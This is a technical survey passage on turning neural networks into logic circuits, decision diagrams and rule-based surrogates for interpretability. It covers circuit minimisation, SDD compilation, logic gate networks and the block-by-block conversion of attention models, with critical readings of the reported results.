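A sum of products has only two levels of gates, and for some neurons it needs far more gates than a deeper circuit would. Take a neuron with 20 inputs of weight 1 that fires when at least ten are on. Each set of ten inputs gives a separate prime implicant, and the formula needs all 184,756 of them. A circuit with more levels can add up the inputs with binary adders and compare the total with ten, which takes fewer than 100 gates.

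Programs for multi-level synthesis usually store a circuit as an AND-inverter graph, which contains only two-input ANDs and NOTs. In this form, a OR (b AND c) becomes NOT (NOT a AND NOT (b AND c)). ABC, a widely used open tool, improves the graph through many small changes. Rewriting replaces small pieces with smaller equivalents. For example, it can replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with a AND (b OR c), which saves a gate. Refactoring does the same for larger pieces, and balancing shortens the longest path.

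NullaNet first minimises each neuron alone and then uses ABC on a whole layer, because neurons with the same inputs often have parts in common. In Nazemi and colleagues' example, sharing these parts reduces a layer from 13 gates to seven.

The smallest circuit is not always the easiest to read. "At least ten of the twenty inputs" describes the neuron above more clearly than a drawing of its adders. Majority gates could help, but Ghoukasian and Kratsios deliberately leave them out. They argue that English has no everyday connective for a majority, and cite evidence that people check statements containing "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than those containing "all" or "some".

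### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Most Boolean functions have no small circuit. Describing one function of 20 inputs takes about a million bits, while describing a gate and its connections takes about 34 bits in a circuit of the relevant size. Most functions of 20 inputs therefore need at least 30,000 gates. Single neurons are an exception. Adders can compute any weighted sum, so a few thousand gates are enough for any threshold neuron with 20 inputs.

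Finding the shortest sum of products for a given truth table is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. Whether finding the smallest circuit of any depth is also NP-hard is a long-standing open question. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard under randomised reductions if the table contains don't-cares. When the function is given as a large circuit instead of a table, even checking whether it always outputs 0 is as hard as satisfiability.

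A gate count from Espresso or ABC is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. To show that a network's smallest circuit has 40 gates, you also have to prove that 39 are not enough, and exhaustive searches that could prove this are practical only up to about a dozen gates.

### Inputs that never occur

When a truth-table row is a don't-care, the minimiser can use whichever output gives the smaller circuit. Some rows are don't-cares because earlier layers can't produce those inputs. *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions* (Briscoe, Rague and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neuron that always equals the OR of two others in its layer. Only four of the eight combinations of these three bits can then reach the next layer.

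Some rows are also impossible because of what the inputs mean. Benamira and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a person to be born in the UK, unmarried, without a university education and not born in the US. Nobody is born in both countries, so the last condition is redundant. Leaving the outputs of impossible rows free never changes a label. On three datasets, Benamira and colleagues combined this step with merging filters that behave almost alike, and the total length of the rules fell by 26% to 55%. Accuracy stayed the same on one dataset and fell by 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points on the others, presumably because of the merging.

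Leaving a row's output free is riskier when the row is merely absent from the data. Suppose the row a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 of the neuron a OR (b AND c) never appears in training. If its output is free, the minimiser sets it to 0 and the rule shrinks to "a", which is wrong on that row but correct on the other seven.

The damage depends on how often the eighth row appears in new inputs. If 1,000 independent examples don't contain it, its frequency is probably below 0.3%, since a more common row would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. But a neuron with many inputs has a huge number of unseen rows, and together they can make up a large share of new inputs. The standard Good–Turing estimate of that share is the fraction of training examples whose row appears exactly once. If 30,000 of 60,000 training images each produce a row that no other image does, the estimate is that about half of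 new images will produce rows that did not appear in training.

A wrong output on those rows is likely but not certain. Minimisers usually give a free row the same output as similar rows, and Nazemi and colleagues expect this to help on new inputs. *ReducedLUT* (2024) frees the unseen entries in networks of lookup tables, which cannot change training accuracy. It also cites earlier work in which arbitrary values for such entries did not significantly reduce test accuracy. That evidence may satisfy an engineer, but an auditor often wants to know about unusual inputs, which are most likely to produce unseen rows.

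### Differences that nothing reads

A neuron's output can also be free when it doesn't affect the output of later gates. Suppose h = a OR (b AND c) goes only to a gate that computes h AND NOT a. When a is 1, that gate outputs 0 whatever h is, so h is free on all four rows with a = 1. The neuron can therefore be simplified to "b AND c" without changing the final output.

Entire neurons can disappear this way. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) found in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* that a block of pixels near the middle of the image had no effect on their digit classifier. Only one filter took these pixels as input, and the network's output never depended on that filter.

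These don't-cares can conflict. If two neurons both compute "a" and the next gate joins them with OR, either can be replaced with a constant 0 as long as the other stays. If both are replaced, the output is always 0. So a program has to work out the don't-cares again after each change, or make only changes that are safe together.

### Compiling the network into a decision diagram

Even a small circuit can be hard to analyse. For example, counting the inputs it labels True may take exponential time. Shi and colleagues convert the network into a form that makes such analyses easy.

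An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests the input bits one at a time, always in the same order, and branches after each test until it reaches 0 or 1. Identical parts of the diagram are stored only once. For a OR (b AND c), the diagram tests a and outputs 1 if a is 1. Otherwise it tests b, then c if necessary, so it has three nodes. Randal Bryant proved that every Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced diagram for a fixed order, so two circuits compute the same function exactly when their reduced diagrams for that order are the same. *BDD4BNN* (2021) relies on Bryant's result.

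To build the diagram of a neuron, a program reads the inputs in order and keeps a running total of the weights. Two partial inputs with the same total can share a node. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, a neuron with n inputs needs at most about nW nodes. With real-valued weights, every partial input may have a different total, which gives up to 2ⁱ totals after i inputs. But the remaining n − i inputs can distinguish only about 2^(n−i) of them, so the diagram is widest in the middle, with about 2^(n/2) nodes. That is about a thousand nodes for 20 inputs and far too many to build for 256.

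Rounding a neuron's weights can keep its diagram small enough to build. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Average accuracy was around 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The size of the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A diagram built this way matches the rounded neuron exactly but may disagree with the original.

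To compile a whole network, Shi and colleagues connect the neurons' circuits the way the neurons are connected. They then convert each gate, from the inputs to the output, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which branches on formulas over groups of bits instead of single bits. The last gate's SDD represents the whole network. SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, and joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes about s × t steps.

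An SDD is a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs in which the inputs of an AND never share a bit and the inputs of an OR are never true together. The truth-table rows where it is true can therefore be counted by just multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR. The formula a OR (b AND c) doesn't qualify, because both parts are true when all three bits are 1. Adding the four rows where a is true to the two where "b AND c" is true gives six, one too many. The equivalent formula a OR (NOT a AND b AND c) gives the correct count, 4 + 1 = 5.

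Several other questions also become cheap once the diagram exists:

- Does a given bit matter at all, and does turning it on only ever push the label in one direction?
- How many bits must change before the label of a given input changes? An OBDD answers this by comparing, at each node, the cost of keeping the bit with the cost of flipping it. For the neuron above, the answer is one flip for the input 100 and two for 111.
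- Does a given set of input bits fix the label, whatever the other bits are? For the input 101, the bit a = 1 is enough. Such a set is a reason for the label, and dropping bits one at a time while the rest still fix the label gives a reason with no unnecessary bits. Finding the smallest reason of all can still be hard.

### What the diagrams revealed about digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) exactly, without rounding. Each network distinguishes two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network for zeros and ones was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes.

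For one image of a zero, the smallest reason was three white pixels. The network labels every image with those three pixels white a zero, so Shi and colleagues could fill in the rest to look like a one and still get the label "zero". They concluded that the network had learned which pixels separate the training images, not what a zero or a one is.

They also trained two networks of the same design to tell ones from twos, starting from different random weights.

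| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips to change the label, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips to change the label, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The gap is smaller in the averages over test images, which are more informative because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise. The network with the smaller diagram was less accurate and less robust. A single pair of networks can't establish a pattern, but this pair is a counterexample to the rule that the smaller circuit is always the better classifier.

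### Why the diagrams explode

The size of an OBDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. Consider a function of ten pairs of bits that is 1 if both bits are 1 in at least one pair. If the diagram tests the bits pair by pair, it needs 20 nodes. If it tests the first bit of every pair before any of the second bits, it needs 2,046 nodes, because it has to distinguish every combination of the ten first bits. Different neurons in a network can have different best orders, but the diagram for the whole network can use only one.

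Wide layers cause a similar problem, because a diagram that reads the inputs one by one has to track the running totals of all the neurons in a layer at once. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) compile networks with binary weights and activations into a tensor train, a chain of small numerical tables with one table per input. The time this takes grows roughly as R^W, where W is the number of neurons in the widest layer and R is the largest threshold. If R is 10, that factor is 10¹⁰ for ten neurons and 10²⁰ for twenty. Extra layers add much less time, because the time grows only polynomially with depth.

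Marzouk and colleagues use the chain to compute SHAP values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. They prove that computing these values is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width is fixed. A deep, narrow network can thus be easier to analyse than a shallow, wide one.

### Compilation in 2025 and 2026

Newer compilers handle larger formulas, partly by using less restricted circuit forms. A d-DNNF circuit satisfies the two restrictions that make counting easy but lacks the extra structure of an SDD. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD among the best compilers for this form. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), d4 can compile the rules of 6 × 6 Sudoku, which no SDD compiler can, but still fails on the usual 9 × 9 version. The lack of extra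 structure also makes compiled circuits harder to combine, and Shi and colleagues' gate-by-gate method depends on combining them. Tensor trains are another option, since they can be more compact than OBDDs and support the same fast operations.

Answering a single question about a network may not require compiling it. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) count the small changes to an input that alter a network's label. Translating a few hundred neurons into ordinary clauses can produce millions of clauses, so their solver handles each neuron directly as a condition of the form "at least k of these bits are 1". To estimate a count, it adds random XOR conditions until few enough solutions remain to list. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, so if n remain after m conditions, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ.

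On a benchmark of 960 such counting problems, this method solved 868, compared with 424 for an exact counter that used clauses. Each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. A version that also writes a proof of its work finished 832 problems, and an independent checker confirmed 827 of them. Building the checker also exposed a bug in the solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. The method produces a number and leaves no circuit to inspect, so every new question requires another run.

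## Fitting rules, trees and gates to a network's answers

Every exact method described so far becomes impractical at some size, because there are too many regions, truth-table rows or diagram nodes. A surrogate only has to match the network on a sample of inputs, so the work depends mainly on the size of the sample and of the circuit.

### One decision tree for the whole network

The oldest surrogates are decision trees like those that Trepan grows. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) still starts with a tree in its pipeline for medical data. A standard program fits the tree to the labels the network assigns, and each path through the tree becomes a rule that joins threshold tests on a patient's measurements with AND.

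They then shortened the list of rules. They tried deleting up to three rules at a time and measuring the effect, and separately ranked the rules by how much the tree relies on the measurements each rule tests. They also computed each rule's Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that rule is added to a group of the others.

| Accuracy (number of rules) | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
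|---|---|---|
| Network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14) | 72% (31) |
| Best deletion of three rules | 92% (11) | 73% (28) |
| Rules chosen by measurement importance | 90% (5) | 66% (11) |
| Rules chosen by Shapley value | 92% (4) | 73% (8) |

Deleting rules improves accuracy, probably because the extracted rules overlap and sometimes contradict each other. If each rule were a complete path through a decision tree, exactly one would apply to each patient. But one of the 14 breast cancer rules tests only the texture of the cells, and another tests only their fractal dimension, a measure of how irregular their outline is. They can't both be complete paths, because all paths in a tree begin with the same test.

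Some of the improvement may also be luck. The accuracy after each single deletion corresponds to a whole number of correct cases out of 171, which is 30% of the dataset's 569. Alsowail and colleagues mention only a training set and a test set, so they probably compared the deletions on the test cases themselves. They tried 469 deletions, and the best one increased the number of correctly classified cases by five or six.

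They define agreement with the network but report only accuracies. With two labels, the accuracies limit the possible agreement, because the circuit and network differ exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If the accuracies are p and q, agreement is at most 1 − |p − q| and at least p + q − 1. The four breast cancer rules therefore agree with their network on between 86% and 98% of cases. For the eight diabetes rules the range is 50% to 96%, which is too wide to show much about whether they describe the network.

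### A forest for each neuron

A surrogate can also follow the structure of the network. Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020), in *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, fitted a separate surrogate to each neuron, as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network.
2. Round every neuron's output to a fixed number of bits. With seven bits, three of them after the binary point, the possible values run from −8 to 7.875 in steps of 0.125.
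3. For each neuron, train a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to predict the neuron's rounded output from the rounded outputs of the previous layer.
4. Translate each forest into gates that carry out its comparisons and combine the results of its trees.
5. Connect the forests the way the neurons were connected, and simplify the whole circuit with ABC.

Brudermueller and colleagues chose forests because a tree tests only the bits that mattered in its examples. Each bit that a path leaves out doubles the number of inputs the path covers, so it also applies to similar inputs that were not among the examples.

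They compared the forests with an arithmetic circuit, which performs the network's multiplications and additions on the rounded numbers. One dataset covers which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding need hospital treatment, and the other covers how long patients with HIV survive. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first and 33% on the second. Size is the number of two-input ANDs in the AND-inverter graph.

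| Network and its accuracy | Bits | Arithmetic circuit: accuracy, size | Forests: accuracy, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, 12 hidden neurons, 83.28% | 7 | 70.36%, 14,314 | 83.28%, 50,684 |
| | 18 | 83.28%, 123,389 | 77.65%, 114,011 |
| Bleeding, 22 hidden neurons, 85.93% | 6 | 52.48%, 38,414 | 56.29%, 425,617 |
| | 12 | 45.20%, 150,427 | 59.27%, 214,009 |
| HIV, 15 hidden neurons, 63.20% | 7 | 35.51%, 17,807 | 49.80%, 95,176 |
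| | 32 | 63.20%, 338,757 | 38.91%, 254,579 |
| HIV, 60 hidden neurons, 75.58% | 6 | 34.97%, 106,572 | 37.69%, 83,697 |
| | 32 | 34.97%, 2,173,117 | 39.39%, 2,097,694 |

The forests were more accurate than the arithmetic circuit in six of the eight settings, but they kept the network's accuracy in only one. For the larger networks they were not much better than guessing. The circuit that did keep the network's accuracy has about 50,000 gates, too many for a person to read, though the network has only 12 hidden neurons. A solver can still search it for inputs with a given label, and Brudermueller and colleagues report that most such searches took between a few minutes and a few hours.

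### Networks made of gates

A differentiable logic gate network consists of gates from the start, so it doesn't have to be translated from trees. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Training can't adjust a gate gradually, so during training the network uses a formula in place of each gate, and the formula also accepts values between 0 and 1.

| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
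| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |

On bits, the formulas give the usual outputs. On values between 0 and 1, they give the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent and are 1 with probabilities a and b. They are wrong when the inputs depend on each other. For example, "a AND NOT a" is always false, but its formula a(1 − a) gives 0.25 for a = 0.5.

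There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, one for each way of filling in a truth table with four rows. Each node of the network has 16 positive weights, one per gate, that add up to 1. The node outputs the weighted average of the 16 formulas, which changes smoothly with the weights, so the usual training methods work. After training, discretisation keeps only the gate with the largest weight at each node.

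This last step can change the answers. Take a node with weight 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the soft node outputs 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. After discretisation the node is an AND gate and outputs 0. The two versions differ only when the inputs are unequal, and then by 0.4. Suppose the label is True if the outputs of three such nodes add up to at least 1. If each node receives a 1 and a 0, the soft total is 1.2 and the hard total is 0, so discretisation flips the label. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the soft total would be 0.03 and the label would stay the same.

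Undecided nodes also slow down training. If all 16 weights are equal, the node outputs 0.5 for any input, because half of the gates output 1 on any row of the truth table. The slope is then zero, so no training signal passes back through the node to earlier layers. Less even mixtures still weaken the signal at each layer, which makes deep networks of this kind hard to train. *GateWatch* starts each node as a wire that passes on one of its inputs, and during training it penalises both mixed gates and differences between the soft and hard outputs.

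### Training the gates on another network's scores

Differentiable logic networks can learn from labelled data alone. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) tests whether they learn better with an ordinary network as a teacher. In this version, the logic network learns its gates, the connections between nodes, and the thresholds that turn measurements into bits. Training alternates between the gates and the connections, holding one fixed while adjusting the other. Each class has its own output nodes, and the network predicts the class with the most nodes that output 1.

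The teacher supplies probabilities instead of bare labels. Suppose its scores for two classes are 4 and 0. The usual conversion gives probabilities of 98% and 2%. Dividing the scores by a temperature T = 4 first gives 73% and 27%, which preserves more of the difference between a clear case and a close one. The logic network then minimises

α T² D + (1 − α) C,

where D measures how far its softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and C is the ordinary penalty for missing the correct label. The factor T² compensates for the weaker slopes that a high temperature causes, and α sets how much the teacher counts. Once training is over, the teacher is no longer needed.

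Suh and Jha tried four variants on 20 datasets. The next table compares each variant with the same kind of logic network trained without a teacher. Accuracy in the table is averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Use of the teacher | Datasets better / equal / worse | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and connections, all settings searched together | 10 / 2 / 8 | +0.2 points |
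| Gates and connections, design fixed, only α and T searched | 11 / 0 / 9 | +0.9 points |
| Gates only | 9 / 1 / 10 | −0.6 points |
| Connections only | 11 / 2 / 7 | 0.0 points |

Suh and Jha conclude that distillation improves accuracy, but they base this on the best of the four variants for each dataset. Someone who had to pick one variant in advance would have gained little. Most of the 0.9-point average gain comes from one liver disease dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9%. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 0.2 points.

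They don't report how often the logic networks agree with their teachers. On three datasets, the best logic network was more accurate than its teacher (86.6% against 83.8% on heart disease, for example), so the two must have disagreed on some inputs. The correct labels also influence the training unless α is 1. The results therefore show how well these circuits classify, but not how closely they match their teachers.

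The circuits use about 200 to 180,000 gate operations, compared with 7 to 94 million for the teachers. These counts include the gates that compare measurements with thresholds. One circuit for diagnosing hepatitis C uses only four of the 12 features. For one patient, it counted eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Suh and Jha explain the diagnosis by listing the conditions behind the eight votes. Because the vote was so close, a full explanation would also need the conditions behind the other seven.

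### Rounding and pruning a linear classifier

A surrogate for a linear classifier with binary inputs can start from an exact circuit. Such a classifier is a single threshold neuron, although it may have hundreds of inputs. *GateWatch*, by Spanioli and David, converts classifiers that use the internal activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B as it reads a text to predict something about that text, such as whether it is spam. The input bits come from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Many features have a short description, such as "promotional offers related to insurance or service policies".

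The conversion works as follows:

1. Select the features whose bits differ most in frequency between the two labels, and fit a linear classifier to labelled examples.
2. Multiply the weights and the constant by a common factor and round them to whole numbers.
3. Turn the rounded classifier into gates with chip-design software.
4. If there are too many gates, try replacing the output of each gate with 0, with 1 or with either of its inputs. Measure the accuracy on separate validation examples each time.
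5. Make the least harmful replacements, simplify the circuit and repeat from step 4.

The neuron from the first section fires when 2.3a + 1.1b + 0.9c is at least 1.95. Rounding gives 2a + b + c ≥ 2, which is the circuit a OR (b AND c). Replacing the AND gate with 0 leaves a, replacing it with b leaves a OR b, and replacing it with 1 makes the whole circuit always true. If b and c are rarely both 1 when a is 0, replacing the AND gate with 0 removes both gates and loses almost no accuracy.

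Without the factor in step 2, rounding can change when a condition is true. For example, 0.6b + 0.6c ≥ 1.4 is never true, but rounding it directly gives b + c ≥ 1, which is "b OR c". Multiplying by 10 first gives 6b + 6c ≥ 14, which is still never true.

Spanioli and David tested the method on 24 tasks. They also built circuits in two other ways, by searching directly for short formulas that fit the labelled examples and by training differentiable gates. The table gives mean test accuracy for circuits that read only what the full classifier reads, which is layer 20 at the last token (word or piece of a word), and for circuits that can use features from all 42 layers and all tokens.

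| | Average gates | Layer 20, last token | All layers and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier, 16,384 features | – | 81.66% | – |
| Exact circuit of the rounded classifier | 6,157 | 79.17% | – |
| Pruned circuit, at most five gates | 3.5 | 70.95% | 78.48% |
| Formula search, at most five gates | 3.5 | 74.02% | 80.49% |
| Trained gates | 2.2 | 72.51% | 78.42% |

(The last three gate counts are for the circuits that read all layers and tokens.)

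The best-known result from this work is likely to be the formula search's 80.49% accuracy with 3.5 gates, 1.17 points below the full classifier, but the formula search does not convert a classifier. The pruned circuits are 3.18 points below the full classifier. Both comparisons favour the circuits, because the full classifier uses much less of the language model as input. When the inputs come from the same layer and token, the formula search is 7.64 points behind and the pruned circuits are 10.71 points behind.

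Selecting features, reducing them to bits and rounding the weights together lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. Synthesising an exact circuit from the rounded classifier doesn't change accuracy on any task. Pruning from thousands of gates to at most five lowers accuracy by another 8.2 points. The exact circuits range from nine gates for detecting fake news to 12,383 for questions that require reasoning about quantities.

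Allowing up to ten gates did not help the pruned circuits, whose accuracy was 78.17% with all layers and tokens. One likely reason is that most choices were based on only 100 validation examples. With so few examples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between replacements are hard to detect.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by using gates, Spanioli and David trained ordinary classifiers on the same features that each small circuit uses. These classifiers were at most 1.2 points more accurate than the pruned circuits and about as accurate as the circuits from the formula search. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from having so few features. The formula search was 2.57 points more accurate than the full classifier on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as detecting spam or sentiment, but 5.58 points less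 accurate on 11 tasks that involve relations, such as whether two questions mean the same thing.

Pruning maximises accuracy on the correct labels, not agreement with the original classifier, so the small circuits are best read as new classifiers. The descriptions of their input features may also mislead a reader, because another program generated them. In a circuit that judges whether a sentence answers a question, two of the five features are described as "intellectual property and its management" and "phrases indicating social awareness or activism". These descriptions do not explain why the circuit works, even though its gates are explicit.

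### Decoding rules from activation patterns

Instead of starting from features with names, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, look for bits inside the network and name them afterwards. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. In a chosen layer, find the neurons that are on for at least 95% of the training inputs of that class and are specific to it.
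2. In the layer before, find the neurons that contribute most to them, measured by weight times average output.
3. Turn each contributing neuron into a bit by choosing a threshold. The best threshold maximises the share of the class at or above it plus the share of all other inputs below it.
4. Run the training inputs of the class through the network and record every combination of bits that occurs.
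5. Join the bits of each combination with AND, and the combinations with OR.

Their small example is a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons that uses four measurements of an iris to classify it as one of three species. For the species setosa, steps 1 and 2 select neurons 3, 4, 10 and 11 in the first layer. All four bits are on for 39 of the 40 training flowers, and only bit 4 is off for the other flower. Bit 4 is therefore unnecessary, and the rule is "3 AND 10 AND 11". The rule for virginica is "5 AND 6 AND 9". Versicolor has no specific neurons, and its rule is that bits 3, 4, 8, 10 and 11 are all off.

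Each bit is a linear test on the measurements, since it comes from the first layer. Geng and colleagues report that the rules made the same number of each kind of error as the network. But a flower with only bits 5, 6 and 9 on satisfies the shortened rules for both virginica and versicolor. Three virginicas in the data had these bits on and bit 8 off, so the result probably depends on which rule comes first. Replacing the linear tests with thresholds on single measurements, such as petal length, gave an accuracy of 95.83%, compared with 96.67% for an ordinary decision tree.

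The rules become much longer for images.

| | MNIST digits | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | four layers of 256 neurons | ResNet-50 |
| Bits per class | 18 on average | 15 |
| Combinations per class | 1,636 on average | 236 on average |
| Accuracy of the network | 97.64% | 76.13% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 89.38% | 71.27% |

The rule for a single digit has about 30,000 literals, at 18 bits per combination. It is a list of the combinations that occurred in training, except those with fewer than three bits on, which Geng and colleagues removed. The bits are easier to understand, because many first-layer weights on MNIST look like templates of a digit or part of one, such as the upper half of a 5. When Geng and colleagues replaced the bits with a simple comparison between image and template, accuracy fell to 83.44%.

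The bits come from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a deep image classifier. To name a bit, the researchers found the part of the image where its neuron responds most and covered it up. If the bit turned off, they looked for what such parts have in common across many images. This gave rules such as "nose AND ears AND legs" for English springer spaniels. The rule covers all 892 springer images they examined. However, ImageNet contains more than a hundred other dog breeds, which also have noses, ears and legs, and the springer count does not show how many of those dogs satisfy the rule.

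### How the failures show

A tree fitted to the whole network tends to fail on inputs unlike those in its sample. High accuracy on test cases from the same source can hide this. A direct check is to generate inputs that are rare in the sample, label them with the network, and see whether the tree gives the same labels.

With a forest for each neuron, small errors accumulate. If 14 forests each matched their neuron 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 14 would be right on only 49% of inputs. Errors can also arise because each forest is trained on the network's own values but later receives the outputs of other forests, which may form combinations absent from its training data. The full circuit can therefore perform close to guessing even though each forest works well when tested alone on the network's values.

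Discretisation loss is easier to measure, by comparing the labels that the soft and hard versions of a logic gate network give the same inputs. If the labels differ, the nodes to examine are those without a dominant gate.

A circuit with too few input bits fails through collisions, where two examples with different labels have identical bits, as happened with the coarse thresholds in the first section. In *GateWatch*, collisions were common in the task of recognising sad tweets:

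| Number of features | Examples involved in collisions | Test examples with a new combination of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | – |
| 16 | 52% | 46% |
| 32 | 8% | 87% |
| 128 | 0.2% | 93% |

Adding features removes the collisions, but then most new inputs have combinations of feature values that never occurred in training, and the circuit's answers on them depend on how it fills in the missing rows. For a surrogate, the collisions that matter are between inputs that the network labels differently. Counting them before fitting the surrogate gives an upper limit on how often it can agree with the network.

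Rules decoded from activations have the same difficulty with new combinations, but Geng and colleagues made it visible on MNIST. Their rules label an input only if it matches the combinations of exactly one class. Otherwise they give no label, and a person can inspect the case. An input that matches only the wrong class still gets a wrong label without warning, so the share of unlabelled inputs and the share of wrong labels need separate figures.

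## Converting an attention network block by block

None of the surrogates described so far replaces every layer of a modern language model. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) attempt this with DistilGPT2, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, and BERT-base, a Google model with 109 million. Both models first had extra training to label tweets as anger, joy, sadness or optimism, a task from the *TweetEval* benchmark (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020). The best circuits run without the network but give a different label from it on about 30% of test tweets, so they are surrogates.

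### Why attention resists tabulation

A language model represents each token (word or word piece) by a list of numbers, 768 of them in both of these models. A series of blocks, each with several layers, updates the lists. Attention is the part of a block that passes information between tokens. In the standard form, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), each token gets three more lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network multiplies one token's query by another token's key, number by number, then adds the products and divides the sum by a constant to get that key's score. The softmax function turns the scores of all the keys into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 5, 7, 6 and 2 become weights of about 9%, 66%, 24% and 0.4%. The output is the weighted average of the values. Each block in the two models has 12 units, called heads, that do this in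 parallel.

Methods that replace multiplication with truth tables usually rely on fixed weights. If one factor is always 3 and the other is an eight-bit number, the table has 256 rows. In attention, both factors are activations, which the network computes from its input. A table for the product of two eight-bit activations has 65,536 rows, and a head's score depends on 128 activations at once. *LEAF* (Cox, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trains attention networks for FPGAs, therefore tabulates only the multiplications by fixed weights and uses ordinary arithmetic for products of two activations. For a network that classifies sprays of particles at CERN, the number of lookup tables fell from 180,000 to 62,000, although about a third of the saving came from a newer compiler.

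Logic circuits can multiply two activations exactly. Li and colleagues built a multiplier for eight-bit numbers from 240 ANDs of literals, and it made no errors on the 64,516 pairs of finite values. When this multiplier computed all of BERT's attention products, BERT gave the same label on every validation and test tweet. But this version still performs every multiplication of the original network, so it is no easier to read.

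### From codes to votes

The readable circuit avoids the multiplication by making both factors very coarse. At the input of each block, every token has one of a limited number of states in place of its 768 numbers. It also has a fixed code that depends only on which word piece it is. A stored table gives the starting state and the code for each word piece at each position in the tweet. Every block then works as follows:

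1. Each head turns the token's state into a short query code, and turns the state and fixed code of each token it may attend to into short key codes.
2. Small tables give a whole number for each pair of codes and for the position of the key. The sum of these numbers is the key's score.
3. The head selects some of the keys and ignores the others.
4. Counters turn the selection into bits, such as "head 8 selects a key in state A" or "head 0 selects at least two keys in state B".
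5. Rules over these bits and the token's own state determine its next state.

After the last block, the label depends on a single token. For DistilGPT2 this is an extra token at the end of the tweet, and for BERT it is one at the start. Each bit that is on in this token adds a fixed whole number of votes, positive or negative, to each class, and the class with the largest total becomes the label.

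Two four-bit codes, for instance, form only 256 pairs, so Quine–McCluskey can minimise the table in step 2 exactly. Step 1, however, loses information because a head treats all tokens with the same query code alike.

Li and colleagues tried two ways to select keys. The first keeps every key whose score is within a small margin of the best. With the scores 5, 7, 6 and 2 and a margin of 1, it selects the second and third keys and weights them equally, although softmax would give them 66% and 24%. The second uses a learned rule based on the two tokens' codes and the key's position. They trained this rule to match the network's own attention, rounded to "selected" or "not selected". With this version, every step before the vote is a rule. However, the rule is applied to each key separately, so it cannot account for a better match elsewhere in the tweet.

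The rules in step 5 depend on many bits, and the examples for them come from the partly converted network, which is noisy. The minimiser therefore keeps a combination of bits only if enough data support it, and prefers short rules. The preprint describes this criterion without a formula and doesn't report the number of states or the lengths of the codes, so another team could not repeat the conversion exactly.

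### Replacing blocks from the output down

Li and colleagues convert the last block first. They then freeze its circuit, retrain the blocks below to work well with it, and convert the next block down. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had already used gradual replacement in *BERT-of-Theseus*. They swapped pairs of layers for single layers at random during training, which made BERT nearly twice as fast and kept more than 98% of its performance. Their replacements were ordinary layers, so training could keep adjusting them once they were all in place. Li and colleagues can't adjust a frozen circuit, so they retrain the remaining soft blocks to fit it.

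Starting at the output has the advantage that the circuit above a block is already known. If that circuit gives the same output for two states, the difference between them is a don't-care, and they can be merged. Starting at the input would mean preserving many distinctions without knowing whether any later circuit would use them.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the total error (Proposition 3.2). For each tweet, they fix a target output for every block. A block's error is the share of tweets on which its input matches the target but its output does not, counting only differences that the next circuit reads. The share of tweets that the whole circuit mislabels is at most the sum of the errors of the blocks and the final vote. If neither a block nor the vote fails on a tweet, each block passes on the right input and the final label is correct. A wrong label therefore requires at least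 one failure, and the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. With six blocks and a vote that each fail on 3% of tweets, at most 21% of labels are wrong.

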